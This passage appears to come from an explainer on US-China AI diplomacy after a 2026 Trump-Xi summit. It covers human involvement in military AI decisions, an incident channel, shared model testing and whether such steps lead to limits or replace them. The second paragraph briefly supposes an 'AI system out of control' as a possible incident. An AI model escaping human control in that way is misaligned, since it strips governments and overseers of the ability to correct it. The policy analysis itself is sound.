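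Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen later that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It goes beyond the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe a general who weighs each strike or a junior officer who approves one every few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

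These steps could plausibly lead to limits. To use the incident channel, officials will have to decide what counts as an incident, and a shared definition of an AI system out of control would provide most of what a trigger needs. If both countries test models in similar ways, they may one day agree on a result that neither country's models should exceed. Regular meetings also let the officials who would negotiate a pause get to know each other without either leader having to propose one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts told ABC News that modest steps like these might make closer ties possible as AI spreads.

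The case that they replace limits is at least as strong. Negotiators had already been working on the test ban for five years when the hotline was set up, so the hotline did not produce it. Nobody is negotiating a limit on AI, and Trump has ruled out slowing down. A leader who can tell worried voters that talks are under way has less need to offer them anything more. Warnings about incidents may also make racing feel safer, since each side expects to hear of the other's accidents in time. The nuclear understanding with Biden had still not led to any limit on AI development two years later. Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists who studied what presidents give up to get treaties, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult to take "aggressive action together".

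The two leaders could narrow their disagreement by publishing a definition of an incident or signing a joint sentence on military decisions. Either step would commit them to more than they have accepted so far, without stopping any training runs. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
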